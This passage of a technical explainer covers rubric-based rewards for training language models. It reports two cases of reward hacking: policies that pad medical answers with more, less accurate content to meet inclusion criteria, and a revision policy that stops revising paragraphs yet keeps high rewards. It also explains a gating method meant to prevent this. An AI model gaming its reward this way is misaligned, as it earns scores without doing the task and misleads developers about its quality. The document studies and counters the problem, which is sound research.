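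The signal works only if the policy writes good answers when it sees the rubric. It did so on the medical questions, where the panel gave the starting policy 0.75 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.25 without it. After training with the weak judge, the policy still scored less than 0.4 without the rubric. The gap measures only how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it also can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

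### What the rubric leaves out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the starting policy with answers from the policy trained on medical questions using the strong judge. The panel made each comparison once with the rubric and once without it.

On 432 questions, a majority of the panel had a clear preference both times. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 373 of them (86%). Without it, the panel preferred the starting policy on 355 (82%). The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

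| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics mostly reward answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90% of the weight was for content, disclaimers or style that an answer should contain, and 9% was for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more incorrect claims.

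Suppose, for example, that a rubric gives 9 points for each of ten facts and 10 points for containing no incorrect statements. An answer with five of the facts and no errors earns 55 points, while one with eight of the facts and four errors earns 72. Once an answer contains one error, further errors don't lower its score, so the policy has an incentive to keep adding material, even if the judge applies the rubric perfectly.

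The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where about 23% of the weight is for avoiding faults. With the HealthBench rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% of questions with clear preferences. Without the rubrics, it preferred the starting policy on 57%. The trained policy's higher HealthBench score therefore doesn't establish that its answers were better overall.

The instructions for grading without the rubric may explain part of the disagreement. The panel had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. A panel with more neutral instructions might have penalized length less. The results also don't prove that the balance of the rubrics caused the decline, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a policy on rubrics that gave more weight to accuracy and conciseness.

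A stronger judge reduced the loss in quality. When one panel member rated overall quality without the rubric, scores on medical questions fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. On scientific questions, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. No run produced a policy that this grader rated above the starting one.

### Using the rubric as a gate

If a policy can raise its score by adding whatever a rubric lists, a developer can use the rubric only to reject bad answers and take the reward from another source. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) does this for tasks that have a good reference answer but no program to check the policy's answer. These tasks include revising a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments and answering medical questions.

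The reward measures whether the policy's reasoning makes the reference answer more likely. After the policy has written its reasoning, the code calculates the probability pⱼ of each token in the reference answer. Most of these probabilities hardly depend on the reasoning, so the code gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities vary between attempts:

reward = Σ wⱼpⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(ωσⱼ)

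Here σⱼ is the standard deviation of token j's probability across the group's attempts, and ω controls how much that variation matters. The code also limits very high and very low probabilities.

This reward does not use the policy's final answer. It also ranks the attempts in a group even if all of them are bad, and GRPO then magnifies the differences. On the revision task, a policy trained without a gate stopped revising the paragraphs while still earning high rewards.

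To prevent this, the starting model writes up to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, all of which the reference answer must satisfy. It then checks the final answers against them. A group of 16 answers counts only if it passes two tests:

- At least one answer in the group meets each criterion.
- Each of the four answers with the highest rewards meets at least 60% of the criteria.

If a group fails either test, the code skips it for that step, and the policy tries the prompt again later in training. The gate rejected about 20% of groups on the revision task and 10% on the medical one. It leaves the rewards unchanged and only removes failing groups from the step, unlike the gates that give each wrong answer a reward of zero.

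Xu and colleagues compared the gate with adding a rubric score to the reward. The table shows how often each version of Qwen3-14B beat the starting model, according to OpenAI's o4-mini, so 50% means no improvement:

| Training | Revision | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score alone | 55.9% | 53.4% |
| Reference reward alone | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Reference reward plus rubric score | 54.6% | 52.1% |
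| Reference reward with gate | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| Reference reward with gate and filter | 63.7% | 57.6% |

The filter in the last row mainly keeps prompts where the probabilities vary a lot between attempts, so that training doesn't magnify meaningless differences. Adding the rubric score to the reference reward did worse than using either alone, and the policy again stopped revising paragraphs. An unrevised paragraph could still earn some rubric points and a high reference reward, whereas the gate excluded groups in which no answer met the basic requirements.

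It's less certain that the gate explains the whole difference. Xu and colleagues describe the rubric judgements as identical in the two versions. But in their description of the rubric reward, GPT-5 writes graded criteria and GPT-4o scores them, while the gate uses yes-or-no criteria that the starting model writes and checks. Some of the difference between adding a score and using a gate may therefore come from different rubrics or judges.

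A gate of this kind should also be harder to exploit than a rubric score, because an answer's own reward doesn't rise when the judge wrongly marks a criterion as met. The mistake matters only if it changes whether the whole group counts. Even though meeting the criteria earned no points, the share met rose from 46% to 81% on new revision tasks and from 52% to 78% on new medical questions.

The medical comparison has the same weakness as the rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. Because o4-mini chose the answer that better satisfied a rubric, it could have missed a loss of accuracy or conciseness that the rubric didn't cover. On HealthBench, which also uses rubrics, the model scored 48.7 before training and 49.3 after.

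The method also needs a reference answer for every prompt, which rules out tasks such as creative writing. The reference can come from a model instead of a person. When Xu and colleagues used answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the trained model still beat the starting one on 57.4% of revision tasks and 55.1% of medical questions.
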